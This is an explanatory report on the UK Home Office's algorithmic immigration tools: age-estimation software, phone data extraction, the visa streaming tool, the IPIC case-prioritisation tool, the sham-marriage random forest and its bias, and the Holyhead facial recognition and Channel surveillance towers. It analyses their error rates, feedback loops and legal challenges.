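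Very few of the images resembled real cases. Only about 500 people in the test had photographs from their first encounter with officials, and those photographs were "routinely worse" than ones taken of the same people months later. Officials also thought trauma and hard travel might make people look older, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of bad photographs. The cause hardly matters for a child arriving at the border, because both problems are likely to be present.

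Cognitec replied that every algorithm NIST tests has demographic bias, often related to image quality, and that its own algorithm has low bias compared with others of similar accuracy. Error rates and gaps between demographic groups are falling among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, and Cognitec's reached the top five on Challenge 25, a test of how often software estimates that someone under 18 is 25 or older. But an algorithm can do well on that test and still estimate that most 16-year-olds are over 18.

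### What would happen to 1,000 teenagers?

As an illustration, imagined figures can show how an average error of 2.5 years would affect children. If the software assessed 500 people aged 16 and 500 aged 17, each halfway to their next birthday, and its errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, a mean absolute error of 2.5 years would correspond to a standard deviation of about 3.1 years. The software would then estimate that about 380 of the 1,000 children were 18 or over, including about 160 of the 16-year-olds and 220 of the 17-year-olds.

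The usual remedy is a safety margin. Shops that sell alcohol often ask for proof of age from anyone who looks under 25, and the Home Office could ignore any estimate below some higher age, known as the challenge age. The next table shows the effect. Because the leaked test found that estimates for teenagers tend to be too high, the third column shows the result if every estimate is a year higher. The last column shows how many of 1,000 people aged 20 would have their estimates ignored, assuming estimates are right on average.

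| Software counts a person as an adult from an estimate of | Children counted as adults, per 1,000 | The same, if estimates run a year too high | 20-year-olds not counted as adults, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 380 | 500 | 210 |
| 21 | 100 | 170 | 560 |
| 25 | 6 | 14 | 920 |

*Illustrative figures, rounded.*

With a challenge age of 25, the software would almost never count a child as an adult, but it would be little use for identifying 20-year-olds as adults. It would count children as adults far too often at a challenge age of 18 to justify treating anyone as an adult. The Home Office guide mentions a possible margin but doesn't set one.

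Real results could be worse than the table. In the example, 32% of the 16-year-olds are classed as adults, close to the share of more than a third that Lighthouse Reports found with the good photographs. With the border photographs, it found two-thirds. For the example to reach that share with the same spread of errors, the estimates for 16-year-olds would have to be nearly three years too high on average.

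A margin doesn't remove the difference between groups either. With a challenge age of 18, Cognitec's algorithm was more than twice as likely to misclassify West African 16-year-olds as adults as it was Eastern European ones, and with a challenge age of 24 it was more than ten times as likely. But this ratio can rise even when a margin reduces errors for both groups. If the error rates fell from 50% for West Africans and 22% for Eastern Europeans to 5% and 0.5%, for instance, the ratio would rise from about two to ten. West African children would still be better off because far fewer would be misclassified, though they would make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

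### Would it improve on the officers?

The Home Office argues that officers already make decisions about age under pressure, and that software with known limits would let them test their own judgement. It promises that an officer will always make the decision, and that anyone whose age remains uncertain will be treated as a child until a further assessment. Bolt's findings support this argument, since they show how unreliable the existing decisions can be.

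Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls for the Home Office to scrap the plan, on the grounds that it would add an unreliable technology to an already flawed process. In Human Rights Watch's *UK*, an open letter to Norris, 63 organisations, including ORG, point out that the error is large at the ages that matter and that the children affected are mostly people of colour. They also argue that trauma, malnutrition and months of travel can age a child's face, so software trained on other children may not work on them.

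In the letter, the signatories also ask for the test results, which the Home Office has called "promising" but has not published. They also want the equality assessments and any data protection impact assessment (DPIA), an organisation's assessment of the privacy risks of a use of personal data.

Open Rights Group's argument that the technology could never be lawful is weaker. The group sees no lawful way for the Home Office or a supplier to get consent for training software on photographs of asylum-seeking children. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data, so a lack of consent alone doesn't show that the technology could never be lawful.

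Not all the critics want a ban. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium warned that the technology could create new risks without robust safeguards, according to Electronic Immigration Network.

The effect of age-estimation software depends on which decisions it can change. Suppose a person could be treated as an adult only if two officers agreed and the software estimated the person's age at 25 or over. The software could then prevent officers from wrongly treating someone as an adult but never cause them to do so, and some of the 17% would go to a local authority instead of adult accommodation. If officers could instead use an estimate of 19 to settle their doubts about a 16-year-old, the software would lead to more mistakes.

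The Home Office hasn't committed to the first approach, and its publicity suggests something closer to the second. Norris said the technology would help ensure that people who game the system are "identified, detained and removed without delay". Even under the first approach, officers might take less care if they expected the software to catch their mistakes. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told Lighthouse Reports that people tend to trust a computer's answer over their own judgement, which makes the promise that a human will decide less reassuring.

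The Home Office could test this before 2027 by running the software on photographs from first encounters, asking officers to judge the same people, and comparing both sets of results with social workers' later assessments. Those assessments can also be wrong, but they are the best available check when there is no birth certificate. The Home Office would have to take seriously the overturned decisions that Bolt found its staff dismissing.

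### What officers can get from a phone

Officers extract data from a phone by seizing it and using special tools to read or copy its contents. According to *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026), a guide by the campaign group Privacy International, these tools can reach photographs, contacts and social media accounts, and sometimes content the owner has deleted. They can also reach metadata, such as where someone took a photograph and whom they sent it to. An investigator may be able to use this metadata to reconstruct a person's whole journey.

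A phone can hold more messages than an officer has time to read, perhaps in a language the officer doesn't know. Software can search a phone for particular words or numbers, sort pictures by what they show, plot locations on a map and find contacts that several phones share. An immigration investigator might look for payments to a smuggler, messages arranging a crossing or a video of the person steering the boat. Some of this needs no AI. A fixed rule can find a known smuggler's number, but finding every picture of a dinghy among thousands takes image recognition.

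The results can be misleading. Privacy International warns that data may be old or out of context, and that on a shared or second-hand phone it may belong to someone else. Having a smuggler's number is also weak evidence of smuggling, because a paying passenger would have it too. Losing the phone also harms the owner, who may have no other way to reach their family or a lawyer.

### The 2022 ruling and the 2025 powers

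The Home Office used to have a secret, blanket practice of seizing phones from people arriving by small boat. In 2022 the High Court ruled that this breached data protection law and the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court also ordered the Home Office to provide a remedy to thousands of people, according to *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill* (Alsherif, 2025), evidence written for ORG.

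On Alsherif's account, the practice was unlawful because it was covert and indiscriminate. A public power with conditions could still be lawful, and the government then proposed one in the bill that became the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025. Alsherif described the bill in March 2025, while MPs were still examining it, so details may have changed before it became law. She wrote that it covered people who entered the UK without the proper documents. Officers with reasonable grounds for suspicion could search them for phones and laptops without a warrant, copy and use the data, keep it for as long as they thought necessary, and pass it to other agencies.

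The new power differs from the old practice mainly in requiring reasonable grounds, but Alsherif doubts that this will restrain officers much. Almost anyone who crosses the Channel in a small boat has dealt with smugglers, directly or through someone else, so officers might presume that nearly every phone on board holds relevant information. The new power could then lead to much the same searches that the court ruled against. Data on how many phones officers seize, and from what share of arrivals, would show whether she is right.

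### Does AI sift the phones?

ORG lists phone searches among the tasks that AI performs in the immigration system, but doesn't make clear whether this use is live or on trial. The evidence for phone searches in general is much better. Privacy International names the UK among the countries that have extracted data from the phones of people arriving by small boat, and the High Court case was about this practice. But extraction doesn't require AI, and Alsherif objects to how much the search powers let officers copy and keep, without mentioning AI sifting. ORG's claim may still be true, since such software exists and the Home Office has an obvious use for it, but it isn't established without an official document that names a tool or describes a trial.

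If the Home Office does use AI for this, its error rate will matter a great deal, because serious offenders are probably rare among the people searched. Suppose officers extract data from 1,000 phones, ten of which belong to people who organised a crossing. Software that flags 95% of the organisers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag about nine organisers and 50 other people. More than four in five of the people flagged would not have organised a crossing, and an officer would have to read their messages to find that out.

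## How do scoring tools pick out immigration cases and marriages for action?

The Home Office has used scoring tools to choose which visa applications, enforcement cases and planned marriages its staff should examine most closely. Only the marriage tool's results by nationality have become public. It failed more than 20% of couples with an Albanian partner and about 10% of couples with an Indian one, which shows an unequal effect but not its cause. The case against the visa tool, which the Home Office withdrew in 2020, was based mainly on its design. Claims that the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool discriminates are inferred from the data it uses and how it presents its recommendations.

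### From facts to a flag

Officials who use a scoring tool, or triage tool, start with the cases it ranks highest or flags red. Some tools apply rules that staff wrote, such as putting people whose appeals have failed ahead of people whose appeals are still open. Others use a model trained on past cases to identify which facts tended to go with which outcome.

A tool that only sets the order of work can still change what happens to people. If a team has 2,000 cases and time for 200 this month, the order determines whose files officials open. A high rank is bad for someone who could face removal but good for someone who has waited years for an answer.

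Officials also learn much more about the genuine couples a tool wrongly flags than about the sham couples it wrongly passes. An investigator may discover that a flagged couple is genuine, but probably nobody looks again at a couple the tool passed. The records then contain little about the cases that passed, which is a problem when a developer uses them to build the next version.

### The visa tool that the Home Office withdrew

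The Home Office's visa "streaming tool" rated each application red, amber or green, according to *Immigration AI in 2025*, an overview for immigration lawyers (Kapadia, 2025). The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaigning charity, challenged the tool in court with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. They argued that it was irrational and that it discriminated in breach of the Equality Act 2010 (UK Human Rights Blog, *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review*, 2020).

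Their main complaint was about nationality. In a statement reproduced by Electronic Immigration Network, Foxglove said the Home Office kept a "secret list of suspect nationalities", and that people with those nationalities automatically got a red rating and would probably not get a visa. Some universities and non-profit organisations had told Foxglove that they had stopped trying to invite colleagues from certain countries.

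Foxglove also argued that the tool reinforced its own ratings. Its director, Martha Dark, described the mechanism in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* (2021). On her account, it works like this:

1. Officials refuse many applicants from one country.
2. Those refusals justify keeping the country on the list of suspect nationalities.
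3. The next applicants from that country get a red rating, and officials refuse many of them too.
4. The new refusals go into the figures, and the country stays on the list.

This loop can arise without machine learning or even a prejudiced official. An official who examines red applications more closely than green ones will find more reasons to refuse the red ones, even if both groups are equally good.

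Refusal records are poor evidence that some nationalities break visa conditions more often, a claim that a defender of the tool could use to argue that ignoring nationality would waste officers' time. A person who never gets a visa can't overstay it, so the records can't show whether the refusal was right. Data on what visa holders did after they arrived would be better evidence, though it would cover only people officials had let in.

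On 3 August 2020, before any court had ruled, government lawyers wrote to Foxglove that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. According to Relocate Magazine, the Home Office said it would stop from 7 August and, until the new process was ready, would grade applications on "person-centric attributes", such as evidence of previous travel, instead of nationality.

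That promise is strong evidence that nationality had been a factor. The Home Office still rejected the charity's allegations, and said it was redesigning its processes to make them "even more streamlined and secure". It is less certain that feedback pushed up refusals for some countries, because that claim rests on reasoning about how such a loop behaves. Measuring the effect would require refusal rates for similar applicants with different ratings.

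Replacing nationality with previous travel may not break the loop either. Someone refused under a red rating has one fewer trip to show on their next application. People from countries whose citizens need visas for most destinations also tend to have travelled less, so the new criterion could reproduce some of the old pattern.

### IPIC: whose file comes next

IPIC helps immigration enforcement staff choose which case to work on. Open Rights Group's publications don't make clear whether it is a trial or a live system, but Kapadia, citing the *Guardian*, writes that it has been in widespread use since 2019–20 and covers about 41,000 people facing removal action.

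The fullest official description of IPIC is in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection and freedom of information. The Home Office told the regulator that it had built IPIC itself, to save staff from "searching for the next suitable action or record to consider". Each IPIC rule includes or excludes certain conditions. A rule starts with the widest possible pool of records, which managers can narrow to suit their priorities. IPIC then returns the remaining cases in order of priority, with a recommended action.

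The Home Office won't publish the rules, but a hypothetical rule might include everyone whose last appeal has failed, exclude anyone with a new claim pending, and rank people with a valid passport first because they are easier to remove. An official would then see a list of names, each with a recommendation to consider removal.

#### Is it AI?

Chiusi lists IPIC among the Home Office's AI systems and writes that it helps to "prioritise and assess" cases. The Home Office says IPIC is "not trained", and the Commissioner accepted this. If that is right, IPIC uses fixed rules and may not count as AI. Kapadia's description of IPIC as far more sophisticated than the visa tool would then be doubtful. IPIC takes in more data, but it would still be applying fixed rules, even if a rule used 30 facts.

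Fixed rules can create feedback loops, even though they don't pick up prejudice from old cases as a trained model can. If a rule gave priority to people whom officers had encountered before, groups that officers stop more often would move up the list and encounter officers even more often.

#### What the FOI requests revealed

The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents on IPIC after a year of FOI requests and a complaint to the Commissioner. It reported in October 2024 that IPIC processes data on detention, health and vulnerabilities, as well as location data from the GPS tags that some people must wear on immigration bail. Kapadia also lists biometric information, ethnicity and criminal history. Nobody tells the people concerned that an algorithm has sorted their cases.

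Kapadia cites a *Guardian* report that faults in Atlas, the Home Office's main casework system, had left incorrect information on the records of more than 76,000 people, including, in some cases, another person's details. Privacy International warns that such errors could cause IPIC to recommend the wrong person for enforcement. The Home Office says it checks all data and rules once a year using a random sample. That could catch a badly written rule, but it would miss most individual records with the wrong name or immigration status.

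The training materials also show that officials can accept a recommendation far more easily than they can reject one:

| | Accepting | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| What the official does | Clicks one button | Ticks boxes and writes an explanation |
| Time allowed to change the choice | Shorter | Longer |
| What follows | Staff must still enter the action in the casework system | The recommended action doesn't go ahead |

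Privacy International argues that this design pushes busy officials towards accepting. The Home Office replies that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable ones, and that there is no target for either choice. It also points out that accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger any action by itself. Having to enter the recommendation separately gives an official another chance to notice a mistake, but this step may be a formality if the official has already treated the recommendation as settled.

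Asking staff to explain why they reject a recommendation is useful because it helps the designers see when a rule picks out the wrong people. But the Home Office doesn't ask for an explanation when staff accept one, so it has no record that they thought about the case. It could ask for reasons in a random sample of both acceptances and rejections. The layout of the screen alone isn't enough to establish whether officials defer too much to recommendations.

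#### Which decisions does IPIC affect?

Privacy International and the Home Office appear to contradict each other about how IPIC is used. The training materials mention recommendations on EU Settlement Scheme cases, bail conditions and returns (the Home Office's word for removing people from the country). But the Home Office told the Commissioner that it doesn't use IPIC for decisions on permission to enter or stay, removal directions, bail or bail conditions.

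Both accounts could be true, because IPIC might recommend that an official review someone's bail conditions without recommending what they should be. The Home Office describes IPIC in roughly these terms, as a way to choose which case to move "towards some form of conclusion". The Commissioner read the withheld material and let the redactions stand, accepting the Home Office's argument that people could use the details to make their own cases look unimportant. Privacy International finds this illogical, because knowing what IPIC can recommend doesn't reveal how it reaches a recommendation.

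The Home Office has still not listed the decisions that IPIC does affect. It told the Commissioner that the requester had named only some of its many processes, and that it had been right to answer the question literally. Without a list, it is hard to judge the stakes, because "recommendations only" covers both updating an address and considering removal, which carry different risks.

In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the same Commissioner that the Home Office's processing of personal data for IPIC breaks the law (*Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). The complaint also covers a tool for reviewing electronic tags. The 2024 ruling doesn't settle this complaint, because the Commissioner was then ruling on redactions and did not test IPIC's recommendations.

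None of this shows that IPIC treats one nationality or ethnic group worse than another. It processes ethnicity, which raises the question, but a system can store that data without using it in any rule. Even rules that don't use ethnicity can affect groups unequally. Finding out would require the Home Office to publish IPIC's recommendations broken down by group, with the number that officials accepted and the number that turned out to be wrong.

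### How a couple reaches the marriage tool

The evidence on marriages is better, largely because Public Law Project, a legal charity, spent years trying to get it. In law, a sham marriage is one where the couple has no genuine relationship and at least one partner marries to get round immigration control. Public Law Project (2021) revealed that the Home Office had been using an algorithm to look for sham marriages since at least April 2019.

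A couple who want to marry must first give notice to a registrar. As the Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024) sets out, the registrar must refer them to the Home Office if one partner isn't British or Irish, has no settled status under the EU scheme, and has limited or no permission to be in the UK. The registrar must also refer couples who can't show they are exempt, and may attach a report of anything suspicious. Most couples therefore reach the tool because of their immigration status, not because anyone suspected them.

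For England and Wales, the information goes to the tool electronically. Home Office staff assess Scottish and Northern Irish couples by hand against the same risk factors. The result is green or red, which officials also call pass or fail.

Green means the couple can marry after the usual 28-day notice period. Red leads to an investigation and a longer notice period, which openDemocracy's *Thousands of couples face ‘humiliating’ Home Office sham marriage checks* puts at ten weeks. Officials may question the partners separately about their relationship, often at an immigration reporting centre. Couples who don't cooperate and have no reasonable excuse are unlikely to get permission to marry.

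The Home Office told Public Law Project in 2023 that since "at least the end of 2021" a member of staff had reviewed every red-light case before any investigation, according to the legal publisher Legal Action Group. An earlier document had suggested that this didn't always happen.

#### What goes in

The tool is a random forest, a common type of machine learning model made up of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the age gap is larger than ten years. The software works out each tree's questions from a random part of the old cases, then combines the trees' results to assess each new couple. Developers can list the inputs to a random forest, but they can't point to one readable rule that explains a red light.

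The Home Office trained the model in 2018–19 on three years of past referrals. The first version used eight criteria, of which three are public:

- what the registrar noticed about how the couple behaved
- how many journeys they had taken together
- the difference between their ages, in days

In their equality impact assessment, which covers how the tool might affect protected groups, officials wrote that the most powerful features concerned interactions between the partners. They reasoned that registrars meet many couples and can recognise unusual behaviour, and that many flights together suggest a stronger relationship.

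Each of these clues is plausible but could mislead. A partner with insecure immigration status may be unable to leave the UK and return, so a couple who have lived together for years might never have flown together. A registrar may find it odd when a couple avoid touching in public, though this is normal in many cultures. The Home Office accepted that the age criterion could cause some indirect discrimination, where a rule applied to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage without good justification. The youngest and oldest people are more likely to be in couples with a large age gap.

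Accounts differ on whether nationality is an input. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that the tool uses nationality data, though nationality alone doesn't determine the result. Two academics who gave evidence for Public Law Project concluded from the same assessment that nationality is not a criterion. One possible explanation is that the Home Office uses nationality to decide who enters the system but doesn't give it to the model.

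### What the nationality figures show

The equality assessment included a graph of how often couples failed, by nationality. The First-tier Tribunal's *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023) contains a reading of it by one of those academics, Joseph Tomlinson, a professor of public law:

| Nationality of one partner | Share of couples who got a red light | Marriages assessed |
|---|---|---|
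| Albanian, Romanian | 20–25% | More than about 1,250 each |
| Bulgarian, Greek | 20–25% | Fewer than 500 each |
| Pakistani | About 15% | More than about 1,250 |
| Indian | About 10% | More than about 1,250 |

Chance can't explain the gap in failure rates between the larger groups. Among 1,250 marriages, a 20% failure rate means 250 red lights and a 10% rate means 125. The claim that the tool affects nationalities unequally is based on the Home Office's own outcome data.

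Tomlinson also compared the figures with the number of migrants of each nationality in the UK. This comparison is much weaker, as he partly acknowledged, because the tool assesses only couples whom registrars refer, and nationalities differ in how many people marry and how many have secure status. The failure rates avoid this problem because they count only couples who reached the tool.

The Home Office told the Bureau that the system was "not indirectly biased". In the assessment, officials wrote that some nationalities were more likely to fail because their marriages more often had the combination of criteria that leads to a red light. They did not consider this indirect discrimination in itself. Their explanation describes how the model produces the gap, but it isn't evidence that marriages with those features are more often sham.

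Separate figures, which openDemocracy obtained through FOI, cover what happened after referral from 2016 to 2022. Registrars referred 107,432 cases, the Home Office investigated about 15,000, and it found 1,319 sham marriages. The article stresses that this is only 1.2% of referrals, but registrars had to refer most couples whether or not they suspected anything. It is more useful to compare the findings with the number of investigations, about 9% of which found a sham marriage. The other couples investigated went through the questioning and delay without any such finding.

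Even the 9% figure doesn't measure the algorithm's performance, because the Home Office triaged cases without it for about half the period. Some investigated couples may also have given up their plans or deceived the investigators. A breakdown of the figure by nationality is missing. If investigators found a sham in, for example, 9% of Albanian cases and 20% of Indian ones, that would suggest the tool flags Albanian couples on weaker grounds.

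openDemocracy also reports a finding by Public Law Project that couples with an Albanian partner were almost twice as likely to face investigation as those with a Bangladeshi partner, the next highest group. This doesn't match the earlier graph, where Albanians had company near the top. The two may cover different years, or one may count red lights and the other investigations.

In a thesis at Goldsmiths, University of London, Narita (2024) combined interviews, FOI requests and maps of the systems, and concluded that both the visa tool and the marriage tool perpetuate racialised outcomes. Such methods can show how a system works and how people experience it, but they can't separate the effect of bias from real differences in how often couples enter sham marriages.

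### How old investigations can mislead a new tool

Public Law Project's other expert witness, the Oxford computer scientist Reuben Binns, explained how a gap could arise even if no nationality had more sham marriages than another. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 couples, and 50 marriages in each group are sham. The Home Office is more suspicious of Group A, so it investigates 40% of those couples and 10% of Group B. It picks couples at random within each group and always spots a sham marriage when it investigates one.

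| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sham marriages | 50 | 50 |
| Couples investigated | 400 | 100 |
| Sham marriages found | 20 | 5 |
| Found, as a share of all couples | 2% | 0.5% |
| Found, as a share of investigated couples | 5% | 5% |

If the developers count every couple without a finding as genuine, the recorded rate is 2% in Group A and 0.5% in Group B. A tool trained on those records would rate Group A as four times as risky, although the true rate is 5% in both. It wouldn't need data on which group a couple belonged to. If couples in Group A tended to have larger age gaps, it could learn to treat a large age gap as a warning sign.

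Suppose the Home Office then divides its next 500 investigations four to one, in line with the ratings. It again investigates 400 couples in Group A and 100 in Group B, and again finds 20 sham marriages in Group A and 5 in Group B. The new records appear to confirm the tool's ratings. If it instead carries out all 500 investigations in Group A, which the tool rates as riskier, it finds 25 sham marriages there and none in Group B. The next version of the tool would then predict that Group B has no sham marriages.

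Ordinary testing might not reveal the problem. Developers usually keep back some old cases and check whether the model predicts their outcomes. But those cases have the same skew as the ones used for training, so the tool would appear to be right to rate Group A as riskier.

The result depends on how the developers treat couples whom nobody investigated. If they leave those couples out and train only on the 400 and the 100, the rate is 5% for both groups and the bias disappears. The Home Office has said that it used "historic outcomes and associated data on sham marriages", which doesn't make clear how it treated the couples who weren't investigated.

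Leaving them out wouldn't help with Binns's most direct worry, that investigators may search harder in some cases than in others. Suppose officials investigate 100 couples in each of two groups, A and B, and five marriages in each group are sham. If they question Group A thoroughly and find all five, but rush through Group B and find two, Group A looks two and a half times as risky even among investigated couples.

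Binns also said that a model can make more mistakes about a minority even when there is no prejudice in the records. For example, a large age gap might be a good warning sign for most couples but normal in a small community. A model built to be right as often as possible will follow the majority pattern.

He acknowledged that he couldn't tell which of these biases, if any, the tool had, and that the graph could also reflect real differences between nationalities. The graph shows the gap, but the claim that old prejudice caused it rests on reasoning about how such models behave. That claim has some support. According to Legal Action Group, the Home Office had acknowledged that bias in the training data was an ongoing concern. It had also introduced the model partly to reduce the "explicit discrimination" that its previous, rules-based system allowed, and if that system was unfair, its results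 were a poor choice of training data.

The Home Office could learn more by investigating a random sample of all referred couples, including some with a green light. This would show how common sham marriages are among couples with and without a green light, and how many the tool misses. It would also subject more genuine couples to an intrusive investigation, so the sample would have to be small and the questioning limited.

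### The fight over the secret criteria

Public Law Project asked for the criteria in November 2020. The Home Office refused to release most of them, and the Information Commissioner backed the refusal in July 2022. The charity then appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the Commissioner's decisions.

The Home Office said it withheld the list of criteria because organised criminals, who sometimes coerce vulnerable people into sham marriages, would use it to coach couples. Public Law Project replied that it wanted only the criteria, not their weights, so nobody could be sure which changes would turn a red light green. It added that people can't change some characteristics, and that the Home Office had already released three criteria without showing that any harm followed.

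The tribunal dismissed the appeal in February 2023. It found that people would predictably change their behaviour or answers if they knew the criteria. It accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination", but doubted that publishing the criteria would help anyone understand or reduce it, since bias could also enter when registrars refer couples. It said the charity could challenge discrimination in other ways, such as judicial review.

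The list is more useful than that reasoning suggests. Binns had explained that anyone who knows the inputs can compare them with other data to see which are closely linked to nationality. This wouldn't be conclusive, but it would help to distinguish reasonable clues from stand-ins for nationality.

The tribunal's remark about discrimination is also easy to overstate, because the case was about freedom of information, the Home Office was not a party to it, and the tribunal didn't decide whether the Home Office could justify the tool's effects. Public Law Project cited the remark when it launched a separate legal challenge to the tool later that month. The Home Office responded to the new challenge by saying that it took abuse of immigration routes "very seriously", according to BBC News' *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*.

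The Upper Tribunal rejected the charity's further appeal in February 2024. Its task was to look for legal errors, not to decide afresh whether secrecy was wise. The judge saw the hidden criteria in a closed session. He held that the earlier tribunal could reasonably predict harm without examples of people having gamed such a system. On the point about fixed characteristics, he reasoned that a criminal group can't change a person's age but can choose a different person for the marriage.

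By then the list at the centre of the case was out of date. In early 2023, in letters about the separate discrimination challenge, the Home Office had revealed that the tool used six criteria instead of eight. It didn't tell Public Law Project when or why it had changed the criteria, or whether they still included the three that were public.

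## What AI is used to watch the border and predict threats?

Live facial recognition is the best documented of the border systems. In trials at the Port of Holyhead between November 2025 and February 2026, the Home Office scanned 10,264 faces and got two alerts, both correct. Much less is public about the towers and drones that monitor the Channel, and nobody outside the Home Office has good evidence on whether they save lives. Chiusi's warning about a shift to "predictive" enforcement applies better to Cerberus than to the other systems, because the Holyhead cameras are used to find people already on a list, and the towers and drones to find boats already at sea.

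### Live facial recognition at Holyhead

Holyhead, in north Wales, is the UK's main port for ferry passengers from the Republic of Ireland. Both countries belong to the Common Travel Area, which lets British and Irish citizens travel between them without routine immigration checks. The Home Office chose Holyhead for a facial recognition trial after intelligence suggested that people were using this route to return to the UK in breach of deportation orders, according to *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches*, an article by the Belfast news site The Detail.

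Passengers walk through a marked "Zone of Recognition" in front of a camera. The Detail's *Dublin passengers scanned with controversial tech by UK border force* explains that the software turns the features of each face into numbers. It compares these with the numbers for every photograph on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score reaches a set threshold, officers get an alert and can compare the two pictures before deciding whether to stop the person. A higher threshold means fewer false alerts, but the software will also miss more people who are on the watchlist.

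The watchlist covers people under deportation orders and people wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime, according to Biometric Update's *UK live facial recognition trial on again at Holyhead for immigration enforcement*. PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025) reported that Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that ran the trials, worked with two police forces on the first.

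The results come from the Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, which also covers February:

| | 10–12 November 2025 | 27–29 November 2025 | 24–26 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| People on the watchlist | 1,942 | About 4,870 | 6,535 |
| Faces scanned | 2,038 | 5,474 | 2,752 |
| Correct alerts | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| False alerts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrests or other disposals | 0 | 1 | 2 |

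Officers stopped both people who triggered an alert in November, and one stop led to an arrest or other disposal. The Home Office told The Detail that the two November trials cost £50,000, or £25,000 per match. Routine use would probably cost less per day than a short trial.

The two February arrests are harder to interpret because there were no alerts, and the Home Office wouldn't tell The Detail how the arrests were connected to the facial recognition. The software missed the two people if they were on the watchlist, but officers may have stopped them for some other reason, in which case the arrests wouldn't be evidence of how well the software works.

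Elizabeth Farries, of University College Dublin, told The Detail that the results show the technology doesn't work reliably in real conditions. But the lack of alerts doesn't show this, because a reliable system would also have produced none if nobody on the watchlist took a ferry during those three days in February.

The Home Office could measure how many people the software misses by putting photographs of its own staff on a test list and having them walk past the camera. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document* lists the "true recognition rate" as a key measure, but the results table does not include it.

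The Home Office also announced the trials in advance. On 16 February it updated its public page on the technology, *Live facial recognition in Immigration Enforcement* (2025), to say that the next trial would be at Holyhead in the week of 23 February. Advance notice is fairer to passengers, but it also lets anyone breaching a deportation order travel in a different week. The number of matches may therefore underestimate how many people on the watchlist normally use the route.

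#### Why rare targets make false alerts matter

Zero false alerts in 10,264 faces is a good result, but the sample is too small to show that false alerts are extremely rare. The true rate could plausibly be as high as about one in 3,400.

Larger tests suggest a lower rate. Hertfordshire Constabulary cites National Physical Laboratory research that found fewer than one false alert per 10,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and fewer than one per 100,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. The Home Office's software and settings may differ from those in the research.

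False alerts become more common as a watchlist grows because the software compares each face with every person on it. In February, it compared 2,752 faces with a watchlist of 6,535 people, making about 18 million comparisons, any of which could have produced a false match. The watchlist had more than tripled since early November.

The next table shows what might happen if the Home Office scanned a million passengers and the software recognised 90% of those on the watchlist.

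| People on the watchlist among a million passengers | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are false, at one per 10,000 faces | The same, at one per 100,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 36% | 5% |
| 20 | 18 | 85% | 36% |
| 2 | About 2 | 98% | 85% |

*Illustrative figures, rounded.*

The rate in the first row is close to that in the trials, which found two people among about 10,000, though two is too few for a reliable estimate. If the cameras deterred such people from using the route, the rate at Holyhead would fall towards those in the lower rows. Most alerts could then be false even if the software were just as accurate.

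At one false alert per 10,000 faces, the system would wrongly flag 100 of the million passengers. How much this harms them depends on what officers do next. An officer who compares the pictures carefully may not stop the person. But The Detail reports that when the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, he had to show identification and have his fingerprints scanned, and officers inspected him for scars and tattoos. He took the police to court.

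The burden would be more unfair if false alerts fell mainly on one ethnic group. The Home Office wrote in its equality impact assessment, *EIA Facial Recognition*, that it would try to keep anonymised demographic data on false alerts to look for bias, while deleting personal data within 24 hours of an alert. The trials have produced no false alerts so far, so they can't show whether some groups would get more than others.

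Some objections would apply even if the software made no errors. Olga Cronin of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked The Detail how it could be necessary and proportionate to process the biometric data of more than 10,000 people with no connection to wrongdoing. The trials scanned about 5,000 faces for each match, and better software wouldn't change that ratio much if few people on the watchlist travel.

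Biometric Update reports that civil liberties campaigners also warn that the trials introduce checks the Common Travel Area is supposed to avoid, and that the Home Office could later use the equipment for other purposes. The second concern is reasonable even if the current watchlist is narrow, because adding names to a watchlist is much easier than installing cameras at a port.

### Towers on the Channel coast

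Anduril, an American defence company, makes the surveillance towers on England's south-east coast. Each tower carries radar, a daylight camera and a thermal camera, which detects heat and so works in the dark. In outline, the system works like this:

1. The radar sweeps the sea for objects that reflect radio waves.
2. The software points a camera at an object that the radar has picked up.
3. An object-recognition model, trained on labelled images, classifies the object, for instance as a small boat or a yacht.
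4. Anduril's Lattice software combines data from several sensors, so that two towers watching the same dinghy produce one moving point on a map.
5. The operator gets an alert and, according to Privacy International's *Dual-use tech*, a choice of ways to respond.

The Home Office explains why it wants AI to watch the Channel for migrant boats in *Channel Operations Land Based ISR and Common Operating Picture*, a July 2025 notice to possible suppliers. A typical boat is an inflatable about eight metres long that carries 40 to 60 people. It sits about 1.25 metres above the water and usually sets out when waves are up to a metre high. Its soft hull reflects little radar, and it lacks the transponder that many vessels use to broadcast their position.

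A radar sensitive enough to detect such a boat will also pick up a lot of waves, a problem known as clutter. Hall's *Maritime security technologies and coastal neo-fortification*, based partly on fieldwork with volunteer coast watchers, explains that machine learning can help to separate objects by how they move as well as what they are made of. For example, a dinghy that keeps heading towards Dover can stand out from the waves even when its outline is unclear.

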